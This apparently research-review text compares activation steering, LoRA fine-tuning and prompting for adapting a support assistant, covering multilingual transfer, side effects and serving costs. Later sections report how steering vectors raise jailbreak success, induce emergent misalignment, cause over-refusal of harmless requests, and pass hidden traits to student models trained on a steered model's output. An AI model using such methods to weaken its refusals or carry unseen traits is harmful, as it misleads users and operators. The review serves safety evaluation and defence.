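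Their remedy is a form of steering that depends on the input. They rewrote each English argument with letters in place of nouns ("All X need Y") and recorded the model's activations on both versions. Then they trained a small network at each of several layers to turn the activation on an ordinary argument into one like those on abstract arguments. Training pulled the network's output towards abstract arguments with the same correct answer and away from those with the opposite one. When the model reads a new argument, its activations move part of the way towards the network's prediction, ĥ:

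h ← (1 − α_t)h + α_t ĥ

The weight α_t starts at zero where the argument begins and rises steadily to a maximum at the last token. If h = (1, 1, 1), ĥ = (3, 1, −1) and α_t = 0.5, the new activation is (2, 1, 0).

Maraia and colleagues compared this with a variant of LoRA and with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before answering. They trained the steering networks and the LoRA on English arguments only, then tested everything in English and nine other languages. Their main score penalizes a model for relying on plausibility:

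score = accuracy × (1 − gap)

The gap is the difference in accuracy between arguments where logic and plausibility agree and those where they conflict. A model that gets 95% of the first kind right and 65% of the second has an accuracy of 80% and a gap of 0.30, so it scores 56. Random guessing scores about 50, and a model that follows plausibility alone scores 0.

These figures are averages over Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, the three models with results for every method. The first row also averages over three splits of the data, while the other rows come from one of those splits.

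| Method | English | French, Spanish, Italian, German, Russian and Chinese | Bengali, Swahili and Telugu |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 44 | 39 | 50 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 62 | 50 | 53 |
| Steering | 96 | 84 | 66 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA variant) | 95 | 85 | 67 |

Overall, steering and fine-tuning performed equally well, and both did far better than the prompt. SteerScope's formula for retention would give each about 0.9 in the six high-resource languages and about 0.3 in the three low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Telugu). Results in the low-resource languages varied by model, with fine-tuning ahead by 70 to 65 on Qwen and steering ahead by 56 to 54 on Mistral. Neither method did much better than guessing on Mistral.

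This suggests that, for the support company, the model's existing ability in Telugu matters more than the choice between steering and fine-tuning. Maraia and colleagues also trained a classifier to tell valid arguments from invalid ones using the model's activations. Trained only on English, it did badly in the low-resource languages, but a few examples in the test language improved it a great deal. The company would probably gain more from collecting a modest number of Telugu examples than from switching methods.

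### Why the ranking depends on the task

In SteerScope, a prompt asks the model to bring up a subject. Developers train chat models to follow requests like this, and the models can usually do so in any language they know well. Prompting is of limited use when a model understands an instruction but can't follow it reliably. This happened in the logic study, where the instruction was much harder to follow. The prompt explicitly told models to ignore whether the statements were plausible, but they still made mistakes. One model was told that all cows are mammals and that some mammals aren't birds, and it accepted the conclusion that no birds are cows, which is true but doesn't follow.

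Steering and fine-tuning also had more help than prompting. Both learned from well over a thousand English arguments with the right answers, while the prompt contained no worked examples. A prompt with a dozen solved arguments might have narrowed the gap. The gap was also smaller on newer models, at least in English, where chain-of-thought prompting scored 87 on Gemma-3-12B and steering scored 97. These results don't show that prompted models generally reason poorly, particularly since developers now train models to reason at length before they answer.

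The uncertainty policy partly resembles both tasks. A model can follow the instruction "Say so when you aren't sure" in many languages, and SteerScope gives good reason to expect a prompt to work. But deciding which refund deadlines are doubtful takes judgment, and the logic results suggest that an instruction alone may not be enough for that.

### AxBench and the results that followed it

Researchers tend to treat prompting as the method to beat in large part because of AxBench (January 2025). SteerScope uses AxBench's three scores, its judge and much of its training procedure. AxBench tested concepts on English instructions that were new to the methods, so it measured whether a change carried over to ordinary new questions, not to a new language. Prompting scored 0.731 out of 2 on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 and 1.075 on the 9-billion-parameter one. LoRA scored 0.641 and 0.602, difference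 of means 0.178 and 0.322, and sparse autoencoders 0.151 and 0.191. The result was discouraging for a field that had high hopes for sparse autoencoders.

Sparse autoencoders have done better in later work than they did in AxBench. *Steering LLMs?* relabelled their features by matching them to the tags that people had put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". It also tuned the steering strength separately for each feature, where AxBench had used one strength for all of them. With these changes, steering the 9-billion-parameter model came close to the score AxBench had reported for LoRA, so poor labels seem to explain a good part of the original failure. But LoRA had one of the weaker fine-tuning results on that model, well below LoReFT's 0.777. Clearer labels also helped prompting, which stayed ahead of steering. The paper describes steering with features as "controlled damage" to the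 model and recommends it more for research than for products.

The FLAS results challenge the broader conclusion that prompting works best. Jin and colleagues tested FLAS on concepts left out of its training, which is a shift in what the operator wants. FLAS scored 1.015 on the smaller model, compared with 0.762 for prompting, and 1.113 on the larger, compared with 1.091. The lead on the smaller model is convincing, but the 0.022 lead on the larger one is too small to mean much, since it could easily come from the choice of concepts. Jin and colleagues took the prompting scores from earlier papers and had to draw their own held-out concepts because AxBench never published its list.

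Surprisingly, FLAS had the lowest retention of the 13 methods on SteerScope's smaller model. It also trailed prompting on that model in English, with a gain of 0.62 against 0.84. This may be partly because Yang and colleagues trained FLAS on 500 concepts, while Jin and colleagues trained it on about 16,000. In Jin and colleagues' tests, FLAS did not overtake prompting until the number of training concepts reached somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500.

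The two tests also differed in that Jin and colleagues gave FLAS new concepts in English, while Yang and colleagues kept the concepts and changed the language. Even the full version of FLAS was trained on thousands of descriptions but only on English text, so it could handle unfamiliar requests well but unfamiliar languages poorly. Testing the 16,000-concept version in Korean would show how much each explanation contributes. Until someone does that, the support company could reasonably use FLAS to try out a new policy in English, but not assume that the result will carry over to its new markets.

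All these comparisons depend on a judge model whose scores are rough. In AxBench's check of its judge, GPT-4o-mini, the model's ratings had a correlation of 0.58 with those of five people, about the same as the correlation among the people's own ratings (0.57). Both correlations show only moderate agreement.

### Steering for behavior and steering for reasoning

Trained steering did well on logic, but vectors that take less compute to produce seem to help much less with reasoning. *Painless Activation Steering* (Cui and Chen, 2025) automates the contrastive method so that it needs only questions with known answers. In the version closest to ordinary error correction, the model first answers the training questions. The program then takes each question the model got wrong and pairs it once with the right answer and once with the model's wrong answer. It computes a vector from these pairs in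 the usual way, and chooses the layer and strength using separate validation questions.

They tested this method and two variants on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and 18 multiple-choice tasks. The versions built from the model's own answers raised accuracy by 10.1 points on ten tests of social bias, 5.2 on three tests of moral judgment and 34.8 on two tests of truthfulness and sycophancy. On the three tests of knowledge and reasoning, one model improved on every test, while the other two showed little or no consistent gain.

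The bias tests are similar to the uncertainty policy because many of their questions can't be answered from the text. In one example, a Protestant and an atheist discuss trust, and the model has to say which of them is untrustworthy. The right answer is that nobody can tell. Other questions can be answered from the text, so a vector that made the model always say it didn't know would lose points. The company needs the same selective doubt, and an average gain of ten points suggests that even a fixed vector can produce some of it.

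Cui and Chen suggest that the method fails on reasoning because a constant vector changes too little of the model. This can't fully explain the failure, because Gröger and colleagues trained constant vectors, one per layer, that matched LoRA on reasoning tasks. Averaging activations at a single layer may be a poor way to find a vector that helps with reasoning, even if one exists.

Combining steering with prompting or fine-tuning has given encouraging results. Steering alone was not consistently better than putting ten worked examples in the prompt. But adding a steering vector to a model that already had the examples raised accuracy by a further 3.2 points on bias, 4.3 on moral judgment and 16.7 on truthfulness and sycophancy. Cui and Chen also steered a version of Vicuna-7B that others had fine-tuned on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Steering improved it further. Steering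 the original Vicuna worked about as well as combining the two methods, and raised accuracy by 22 points, compared with 9 for fine-tuning. This comparison used one ready-made fine-tuned model and one benchmark, and the small gain from fine-tuning may mean only that the model was not fine-tuned very well.

Most of the test questions came from the same datasets as the training questions, so the study provides little evidence about distribution shift. To test one change of format, Cui and Chen removed the answer options from the bias questions, let the model write freely and had GPT-4o grade the answers. Accuracy was lower than with multiple choice, but the steered models still beat the unsteered ones on all ten tests, which is the more relevant result for the support company.

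### Training a vector on the new inputs

SteerScope and the logic study test whether a change made in English still works outside English. An operator who has noticed a shift in inputs can instead collect examples from the new setting and make a steering vector for that setting. *SALSA* (Yegorova, Gerogiannis and colleagues, 2026) does this for language models that take speech as input. These models combine a speech encoder, which turns sound into vectors, with an ordinary language model. They often do badly with children, less common languages and people who switch between languages.

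SALSA trains one vector v for each layer of the encoder, using recordings with correct transcripts and leaving all the model's weights frozen. After adding the vector, it restores the activation to its original length, so only the direction changes:

h ← ‖h‖ · (h + v) / ‖h + v‖

Yegorova and colleagues measured the error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. It can exceed 100% if the model writes a lot of extra text. For mixed Mandarin and English, they counted Chinese characters instead of words. The table gives the results for Qwen2-Audio-7B. The prompting method searched the same training recordings for similar examples and put them in the model's context.

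| Recordings | Training examples | No change | Examples in the prompt | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, reading and talking | 2,000 | 20.5% | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| Children, repeating sentences | 2,000 | 28.6% | 28.2% | 15.8% |
| Children, talking to a science tutor | 2,000 | 30.5% | 22.1% | 38.7% |
| Mixed Mandarin and English | 2,000 | 88.5% | 173.6% | 47.0% |
| Russian | 2,000 | 87.5% | 119.3% | 24.7% |
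| Twi | 200 | 108.4% | 106.3% | 87.5% |

The most striking result was for Russian, where 200 recordings were enough to lower the error rate to 28.3%. Both halves of the model had been trained on Russian, but separately. The vectors probably helped connect the two halves, which fits the view that steering works best when it removes an obstacle to something the model can already do. Neither half had been trained on Twi, a language of Ghana, and the steered model still got most Twi words wrong. However, there were few Twi recordings, so more data might have helped.

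Steering also worked better in the encoder than in the language model. On the sentence-repetition recordings, vectors in the language model brought only modest gains, and adding them to the encoder vectors did no better than the encoder vectors alone. If the support company took phone calls, a vector in the language model would do little to correct the encoder's errors on a caller's accent.

Yegorova and colleagues didn't include fine-tuning in these comparisons, so the large gains don't show that steering can replace it. The gains were also unreliable. On a second model, Granite-Speech, steering cut errors on all three sets of children's recordings but made almost no difference on mixed Mandarin and English. On the science-tutor recordings, training on 500 examples reduced Qwen2-Audio's error rate to 24.9%, but training on 2,000 raised it to 38.7%, which was worse than with no steering.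 The children in those recordings varied a great deal, and the same set of vectors was used for all of them. A company that trains a vector on new customers' questions should keep some of those questions back for testing, and test again each time it adds data.

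## Side effects on other behavior, capabilities and safety

A vector that makes the support assistant hedge may also change how long its answers are, how friendly it sounds or what it refuses to do. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes across 67 behaviors in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviors include empathy, the use of analogies and strictness in refusing requests. Several matter directly to a support company, such as telling customers how long something will take.

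### How steering one behavior changes others

For each behavior, Ong and colleagues computed a contrastive vector from about 50 pairs of prompts. They kept only the vectors that reliably changed their target behavior, which left 52 on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen. For each vector, they found the range of strengths at which the model still wrote coherent text, and generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths within that range, four answers per strength. A judge model rated every answer on all 67 behaviors, nearly always on a scale from 1 to 4.

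For each vector i and behavior j, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased, and averaged the slopes over the prompts to get M_ij. The side effect is the total change across the vector's range of strengths:

Δ_ij = w_i · M_ij

Here w_i is the width of the range. If the empathy score falls by 2 points per unit of α and the range runs from −0.1 to 0.1, the side effect is 0.2 × −2, or −0.4. The cross-effect matrix contains all of these numbers, with a row for each vector and a column for each behavior. Computing it took about 128,000 answers per model.

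Between 33% and 50% of the pairs had a statistically significant effect, or 22 to 33 side effects per vector. Most were small, with a median of 0.20 to 0.25 points, but a few were larger than one point. Steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly raised its score for initiative (offering unrequested suggestions and next steps) by 1.09 points. Random vectors moved the scores by about 0.007 points, even at a much higher strength.

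About 64% of the variance in the matrix came from one pattern, in which answers became either more elaborate or more terse. Initiative, examples and step-by-step explanation tended to rise and fall together. The company could detect much of this by checking whether its steered answers have become longer or shorter, but it would also need other checks, because roughly half of the significant effects hardly changed when Ong and colleagues removed the pattern.

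The effects were often asymmetric. Where two behaviors each affected the other, the effects had opposite signs in 18% to 26% of cases. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. The company's new policy is very close to steering towards disclosing uncertainty, so its assistant might start telling customers that it isn't sure about a deadline and stop telling them where to check.

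### Forecasting side effects before steering

The cosine between two steering vectors is a weak predictor of side effects, though researchers have often used it on the assumption that similar vectors have similar effects. On behaviors held out from the fit, cosine explained at most 19% of the variance in the matrix of side effects, and the best variant explained 23%. Because cosine is symmetric, it can't predict cases where steering toward A increases B but steering toward B reduces A.

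Ong and colleagues' own forecast avoids this problem by representing the steered behavior and the affected behavior differently:

forecast_ij = (W v_i) · r_j

Here v_i is the steering vector for behavior i, and r_j is a linear probe that detects behavior j from activations a few layers later. The matrix W predicts how a change at the steered layer affects activations at the probe's layer. Both W and the probes are fitted using unsteered answers.

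Suppose W leaves vectors unchanged, thoroughness has the vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −1), and uncertainty has the vector (0.6, 0.8) and the probe (0.5, 1). The cosine between the two vectors is 0.6 in either order. However, the forecast effect of thoroughness on uncertainty is (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = 0.5, and the forecast effect of uncertainty on thoroughness is (0.6, 0.8) · (1, −1) = −0.2.

The method predicted the direction correctly for 68% to 78% of the effects in the tenth it forecast to be largest, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. This is useful, but cosine used the same way did almost as well, at 66% to 75%, and the difference was within the margin of error. The method also identified only about a fifth of the effects that turned out to be large. Effect size was easier to predict from how easily steering disturbs each behavior in general, but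 that information comes from the resource-intensive matrix.

The company could reasonably use such a forecast to decide what to test first, but not to rule out any tests. The scores are also somewhat uncertain. Two judge models agreed closely, but when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviors without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's ranking matched the judge's well enough to meet the study's own standard on only four.

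### Changes in style that quality scores miss

Operators often check steered text with a single quality score, such as perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text. Such a score can miss many changes. *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (Adarsh, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared steered and unsteered answers from three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on 15 features, including formality, depth of reasoning and use of evidence. Of 495 tests, each covering one feature on one dataset and model, 86% showed a significant shift. Steered answers were generally more ambiguous, contradicted themselves more and used more metaphors. No feature had a correlation above 0.38 with perplexity.

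The 86% is better evidence of how common the shifts are than of how large they are, because most of the datasets had about 1,000 questions, enough to detect very small changes. Still, accepting extra ambiguity is a poor choice for a company that wants its assistant to be clear about what it doesn't know.

Adarsh and colleagues also tried to repair the damage with a second vector:

h ← h + αv_b + sβv_d

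The behavior vector v_b does the intended steering, and v_d is a vector for the feature that shifted, such as depth of reasoning. The sign s is 1 to add the feature and −1 to remove it, and β grows in proportion to the size of α. This correction restored the feature in about 78% of the treated answers, and the model preferred the same option as before in about 93%. The test covered six features, and only answers whose score had moved from one end of the scale to the other. Some of those scores were probably extreme by chance and would have been less so on a second rating, so the true success rate may be lower.

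A second vector can also have side effects. On Gemma-3-4B, a vector for thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty. This might help the support company, which wants that behavior, but it would still have to test the two vectors together.

### Keeping the loss of ability within a limit

The procedure Raj used to choose a steering strength controls side effects more directly, by limiting the loss on three multiple-choice tests of general ability. Raj applied it to seven behaviors, steering towards and away from each, on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 56 combinations.

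| Allowed loss on each test | Combinations with any steering | Kept the effect and stayed within the limit on new questions | Joint survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% |

With the one-point limit, the procedure selected no steering in 32 of the 56 combinations. In 23 of the other 24, steering still had its intended effect on the new questions, so nearly all the failures came from lost ability. Raising the limit to three points made far more settings usable, and raising it from three to five added few more.

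The three-point limit protects only the abilities that the tests measure. GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, played no part in choosing the settings, and accuracy on it fell by an average of 10.24 points at the settings chosen under the limit. Raj used only 64 of the problems, so each one is worth about 1.6 points, and the fall was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 combinations. But the average fall is large enough to take seriously. If the support assistant has to add up refunds and delivery charges, the company should include arithmetic among its protected tests.

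Raj had also chosen the settings using questions with two possible answers, and their effects didn't always carry over to free-form writing. Another model, which didn't know which answers came from steered models, rated how strongly each answer showed the behavior on a scale from 0 to 4:

| Behavior | Steered away from it | No steering | Steered towards it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 |
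| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

The sycophancy vector could increase or reduce sycophancy, but the refusal vector could only reduce refusal. Steering either towards or away from hallucination made the models hallucinate slightly more. Raj used only 24 prompts per behavior and didn't check the ratings against human ones, so the small differences may not mean much.

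Some of Llama 3.1's steered free-form answers had not ended after 4,096 tokens, a fault that a choice between two answers can't show. Raj had to exclude 12 of the 288 sets of answers for this reason.

### Refusal of harmful requests

Steering can accidentally weaken or strengthen a chat model's refusals of harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons, even when the vector is for a trait that seems unrelated. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (Li, Fastowski et al., 2026) tested contrastive vectors for such traits on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. On plainly worded harmful requests, steering usually changed the share of unsafe answers by less than 15 percentage points. The effect was much larger on jailbreaks, prompts written to get around refusals. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised their success rate by up to 57 points or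 lowered it by up to 50.

The name of a trait was an unreliable guide to how its vector affected jailbreaking. Vectors for sycophancy and openness generally made the models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made them harder to jailbreak. Steering affected larger models in the Qwen2.5 family more than smaller ones, although the larger models were safer before steering.

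One vector that strengthened refusal made jailbreaks less successful, but it also made the Qwen models refuse many more harmless requests. A support assistant steered this way might refuse to tell a customer how to get bleach out of a coat.

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, recommend testing whether steering preserves unrelated abilities, whether the model still refuses harmful requests, and whether it still refuses them under attack. Li and colleagues' results show why the last test needs to be separate. A company that tried only plainly worded requests could easily mistake an unsafe vector for a safe one.

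Li and colleagues attribute the effect to the angle between a steering vector and the model's refusal direction, which is the model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average on harmless ones. In five of the six models, jailbreaks succeeded less often when the vector pointed along the refusal direction and more often when it pointed against it, with correlations between −0.92 and −0.95. The smallest model showed no such relationship.

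A vector's cosine with the refusal direction is easy to compute, but Ong and colleagues found that it didn't predict the vector's effect on refusal in any of their three models. Both teams tested Qwen2.5-7B, so the choice of models can't fully explain the different results. The teams also measured different things. Li and colleagues counted successful jailbreaks, using vectors for a few traits, mostly related to AI alignment. Ong and colleagues rated how strictly the models handled borderline requests, using about 50 vectors for more everyday behaviors. The cosine may therefore help predict how some vectors affect jailbreaks, but the company shouldn't take a low value as evidence that its uncertainty vector is safe.

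When Li and colleagues removed the part of a vector that lies along the refusal direction, the average change in jailbreak success shrank by only 15% to 25% in the five larger models. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, had more success by learning which part to remove. Their method searches for a direction whose removal makes the steered model refuse harmful requests at least as readily as the unsteered one. The intended behavior must also stay close to what the original vector produced, and the model must not refuse more harmless requests.

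These are the average success rates of jailbreaks for vectors on corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness:

| Model | No steering | Original vector | Refusal direction removed | Learned direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.5% | 35.0% | 33.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 9.0% | 26.8% | 18.8% | 7.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.5% | 12.5% | 10.8% | 2.3% |

Both Qwen models were harder to jailbreak with the repaired vectors than without steering. On Llama, the repair removed most but not all of the vulnerability that steering had added. The tests included kinds of jailbreak not used in training, which makes the result more convincing. However, Li and Kasneci chose the three behaviors because steering works well on them, so the repair may be harder for a vector with a weak effect that the operator needs to keep. The repair also has to be learned separately for each vector,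 and an operator will only do that after noticing or suspecting that the vector affects safety.

### Vectors taken from a narrowly fine-tuned model

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned to write insecure code began to give harmful or hostile answers on unrelated subjects, which they called emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, asked whether a steering vector can cause the same problem in a model that has not been fine-tuned. They fine-tuned models on insecure code, subtracted the original models' average activations from the fine-tuned models' averages on the same prompts, and steered the original models with the difference.

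The effect carried over to harmful requests. On one benchmark of such requests, the original Qwen3.5-27B gave no coherent harmful answers, while the fine-tuned version did so on 19.8% of requests and the steered version on 23.3%. The steered version had the higher rate on both benchmarks for all six models tested. The difference was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, with rates of 0.6% for fine-tuning and 20.5% for steering on the same benchmark. Steered models were also less likely to insert irrelevant code into their answers, so a reader would have had less reason to suspect a problem.

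Whether steering appears to cause worse misalignment than fine-tuning depends on the steering strength, which an operator can adjust. On Qwen3.5-27B, the rate of harmful answers was close to zero at a low strength, rose steeply as the strength increased, and returned to zero when the text became incoherent. Cao and colleagues conclude that steering generally produces more severe misalignment than fine-tuning, but their evidence doesn't quite support this.

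The two benchmarks also may not measure emergent misalignment. Both consist of openly harmful requests, so they mainly test whether a model has stopped refusing. The models that Betley and colleagues studied could still refuse such requests while giving disturbing answers to innocent questions, which these benchmarks would not detect.

Whether the vectors increased harmful answers depended on the training data, which is the most important finding for operators. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code caused no comparable increase, whereas vectors from models fine-tuned on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice all did. A vector extracted from a fine-tuned model seems to carry much of what the fine-tuning changed, including changes the operator didn't want. If the support company fine-tuned a copy of its assistant on hedged answers, some of which also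 gave customers bad advice, a vector extracted from that copy could make the assistant more likely to give bad advice too.

### How fine-tuning and prompting compare

Emergent misalignment counts against fine-tuning as well as steering, since it was first seen in fine-tuned models. Earlier work reviewed by Cao and colleagues found that a rank-1 LoRA is enough to cause it, and that even fine-tuning with no harmful purpose can weaken a model's refusals. Afonin and colleagues found in 2025 that putting narrow harmful examples in a prompt could also make a model broadly misaligned, without changing its weights.

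Fine-tuning can also make a model lose abilities it had before. In tests reported in *Don't Lose Focus* (2026), models fine-tuned with LoRA lost more general ability the more data they were trained on, though operators usually add data to get a better result. The paper's steering method, SKOP, alters the queries that attention uses to look up earlier tokens, and limits the change so that the model still attends to the right ones. It kept over 95% of the effect of unrestricted query steering and reduced the loss of general ability to under 10%. The other steering methods tested all had large losses, so the result supports SKOP's careful design rather than steering in general.

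SteerScope, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, allows a more direct comparison because it scored all the methods on the same scales. These are the results for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2 on English instructions, each out of a possible 2 points:

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for each concept | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
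| One fixed prompt template | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
| A-PSR steering | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 | 0.68 | 0.10 |
| Difference-of-means steering | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 |

Full fine-tuning reduced relevance the most, though Yang and colleagues tested it on far fewer concepts than the other methods. LoRA did less damage than A-PSR but had a weaker effect. Difference of means had the worst trade-off, losing nearly as much relevance, and nearly as much fluency, as it gained in effect.

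The tailored prompt had the mildest side effects, in line with SteerScope's wider finding that no steering method beat it on balance. But the fixed template reduced relevance nearly three times as much for a smaller gain, so the advantage depends on the prompt being well written. Each test gave the model a single instruction, whereas a real system prompt may run to several pages, and the model would have to follow a new line about uncertainty along with everything else in it. An instruction to be careful might also make the assistant refuse questions it could safely answer. Yang and colleagues included false refusals in their overall measure of side effects, but they mostly asked the model to mention a subject, which is less likely to cause false refusals than asking it to be cautious.

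At low strengths, some steering vectors slightly improved the model's scores on unrelated tests, an effect hidden in the averages. The improvement disappeared or became a loss when Yang and colleagues reversed the vector, so it wasn't just an effect of disturbing the model a little. An operator who needs only a slight change in behavior may therefore find a setting that doesn't measurably lower the model's other scores.

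### Steering a model that has already been fine-tuned

The support company has already fine-tuned its assistant on English questions and answers, so a steering vector may not have the same effect on it as on the original model.

In *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, Raedler, Li and colleagues (2025) steered models away from social stereotypes and checked which outputs became less likely. In models that had only been pretrained, steering suppressed the stereotypes, as intended, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed outputs unrelated to the stereotype. An overall bias score can hide this problem because it may improve even when steering suppresses the wrong outputs. Raedler and colleagues hypothesize that fine-tuning makes activations point in more similar directions, so steering along one direction affects more behaviors at once, but they tested only one kind of behavior.

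Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning alters how a model's later layers change an added vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa, who trained models to notice steering, measured this change in a fine-tuned model and in the same model with its LoRA switched off. They could predict it fairly well in both, but the predicted vectors pointed in different directions. The fine-tuned model reported steering when they inserted the vector predicted for it, but not when they inserted the one predicted for the original model. Fine-tuning a model specifically to detect steering is unusual, so ordinary fine-tuning may well have a smaller effect.

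Steering and fine-tuning can still work together. Adila and colleagues got better results from training steering and LoRA jointly than from either alone, and Cui and Chen used steering to improve a model that others had already fine-tuned for truthfulness. The most likely explanation for the difference is that both teams either fitted their steering to the fine-tuned model or trained the two together. The company should therefore compute its uncertainty vector from the fine-tuned assistant. It should also repeat its tests for side effects each time it fine-tunes the assistant again, even if it leaves the vector unchanged.

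### What switching steering off cannot undo

Switching a vector off restores the model at once, since its weights never changed. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) gives some evidence that the effect can be cut short even within a single pass through the model. In experiments with two models on four word tasks, adding a vector at one layer and subtracting it soon afterwards removed its effect on the task, but subtracting it much later did not.

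A conversation already under way is harder to reset. If the company switches off its vector halfway through a chat, the earlier steered answers remain in the model's context, and the model may continue in the same manner. Most systems also cache attention data for earlier tokens, so values computed under steering stay in use until the system discards them. Starting a new conversation solves both problems but may frustrate a customer in the middle of a complaint.

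Being able to remove a faulty vector quickly also doesn't help people who have already received bad answers, such as a customer who missed a refund deadline because the assistant was vague about it. The harm depends mostly on how long the fault goes unnoticed, and many of the side effects described above wouldn't show up in the measures that operators usually watch. The same problem applies to a bad prompt or LoRA.

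Steering can also affect the weights of later models, because companies often fine-tune new models on text written by older ones. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) trained "student" models on sequences of numbers written by a steered model. Within 1,000 training steps, the students' activations had shifted in much the same direction as the steering vector, with a similarity above 0.5 for every trait tested. This happened even with random vectors. The effect was weaker with full fine-tuning, where similarities were above 0.3.

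The training data consisted only of numbers, so nobody could have found the trait by reading it. If the support company trained its next assistant on conversations from the months when steering was on, the vector's temporary effect could become a lasting change in the weights, which switching off the vector would not undo. To prevent this, the company would have to leave those conversations out, which it can do only if it recorded which ones they were.

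## What each method costs to build, run and test

Whether steering is cheaper than fine-tuning depends on which costs are counted, though papers on steering usually present it as the cheap alternative. An operator pays to prepare a change, to store it and switch it on, to run it on every token, and to check that it works. A steering vector costs almost nothing to store and run, but for a company with one assistant, storage and running are rarely the largest costs.

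### Storage and arithmetic for a typical model

Suppose the support assistant has 8 billion parameters, 32 layers and activations of 4,096 entries, and stores each number in 16 bits (two bytes). A steering vector for one layer then takes 8 KB. A rank-16 LoRA on one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, which take 256 KB. If the company trains a LoRA for each of four such matrices in every layer, the total is 32 MB. A full copy of the weights takes 16 GB.

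A 300-token instruction is only about 1 KB of text, but the model has to read it. For each token, a model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so reading the instruction takes

300 × 2 × 8 billion = 4.8 trillion operations

on every request. That sounds like a lot, but a GPU that sustains 500 trillion operations per second would finish in about a hundredth of a second. Over a million requests, the instruction would use less than three GPU-hours.

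| | 300-token instruction | Steering vector | LoRA on 128 matrices | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1 KB | 8 KB | 32 MB | 16 GB |
| Extra operations to read the instruction | 4.8 trillion | None | None | None |
| Extra operations per new token | About 160 million | About 4,000 | About 34 million | None |

The model does about 16 billion operations per new token, so the operations in the bottom row add 1% for the instruction, 0.2% for the LoRA and almost nothing for the vector. The instruction adds operations because each new token attends to 300 more tokens in every layer.

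### Prompt caching and shared LoRAs

The server can avoid most of the 4.8 trillion operations if every conversation starts with the same instruction. Each attention block turns a token's activation into a key, which helps determine how much later tokens draw on it, and a value, which holds the information they draw. The server can compute the instruction's keys and values once, store them in the KV cache, and reuse them for all customers. The vector then saves about 1% of the arithmetic per token compared with the prompt, which is too little to be a reason for choosing either method.

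Cached instructions take up GPU memory. In Llama-3.1-8B, which fits the example, the keys and values take 128 KB per token, so the instruction needs about 38 MB. One shared copy is no problem, but thousands of customers with different instructions would each need their own. In *Memory Inception*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reduce this memory use by storing the keys and values of a piece of guidance only at the layers where it seems to matter. In a 48-layer model with five such layers, guidance of the same length takes 9.6 times less memory, and they report reductions of 6 to 118 times. On university physics problems, their method scored 76.9% on average, against 75.4% with the same guidance in the prompt.

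A server can also batch requests that use different LoRAs, which narrows the gap between steering and LoRA. It keeps one copy of the original weights, computes Wh for all the requests in a batch together, and then adds B(Ah) for each request using that customer's own small matrices. At rank 16, this adds about 0.8% to the arithmetic for each matrix that has a LoRA. Full fine-tuning doesn't allow this, so fifty versions of the assistant would need 800 GB, compared with 1.6 GB for fifty LoRAs and 400 KB for fifty vectors. For a company with one assistant and one policy, even the 16 GB for a fully fine-tuned model is manageable.

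Standard serving software handles prompts without changes, but steering may need extra code. Liu and colleagues used vLLM, a widely used open-source serving engine, for their larger model. The plain and prompted versions ran on its normal path, while their method needed a separate attention path at the selected layers. An operator considering a switch to steering should account for that engineering work.

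### Why steering can invalidate cached computation

Steering can also interfere with caching. If the company adds a vector at the end of layer 13, layers 14 to 32 receive different activations and compute different keys and values. Those cached for these 19 layers without steering are wrong for the steered model. A server that looks up cached data by text alone would mix steered and unsteered data without reporting an error.

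How much steering interferes with caching depends on which tokens the company steers. Contrastive activation addition adds its vector only after the user's prompt, and later tokens can't affect the keys and values of earlier ones, so the cached instruction stays valid. Steering every token, including the prompt, as Ong and colleagues did, requires a separate cached copy of the instruction for each vector and each strength. In the example, each copy takes about 22 MB for the 19 affected layers, almost 3,000 times the size of the vector. If every customer could set the strength on a sliding scale, the server could rarely share those layers of the cache between customers.

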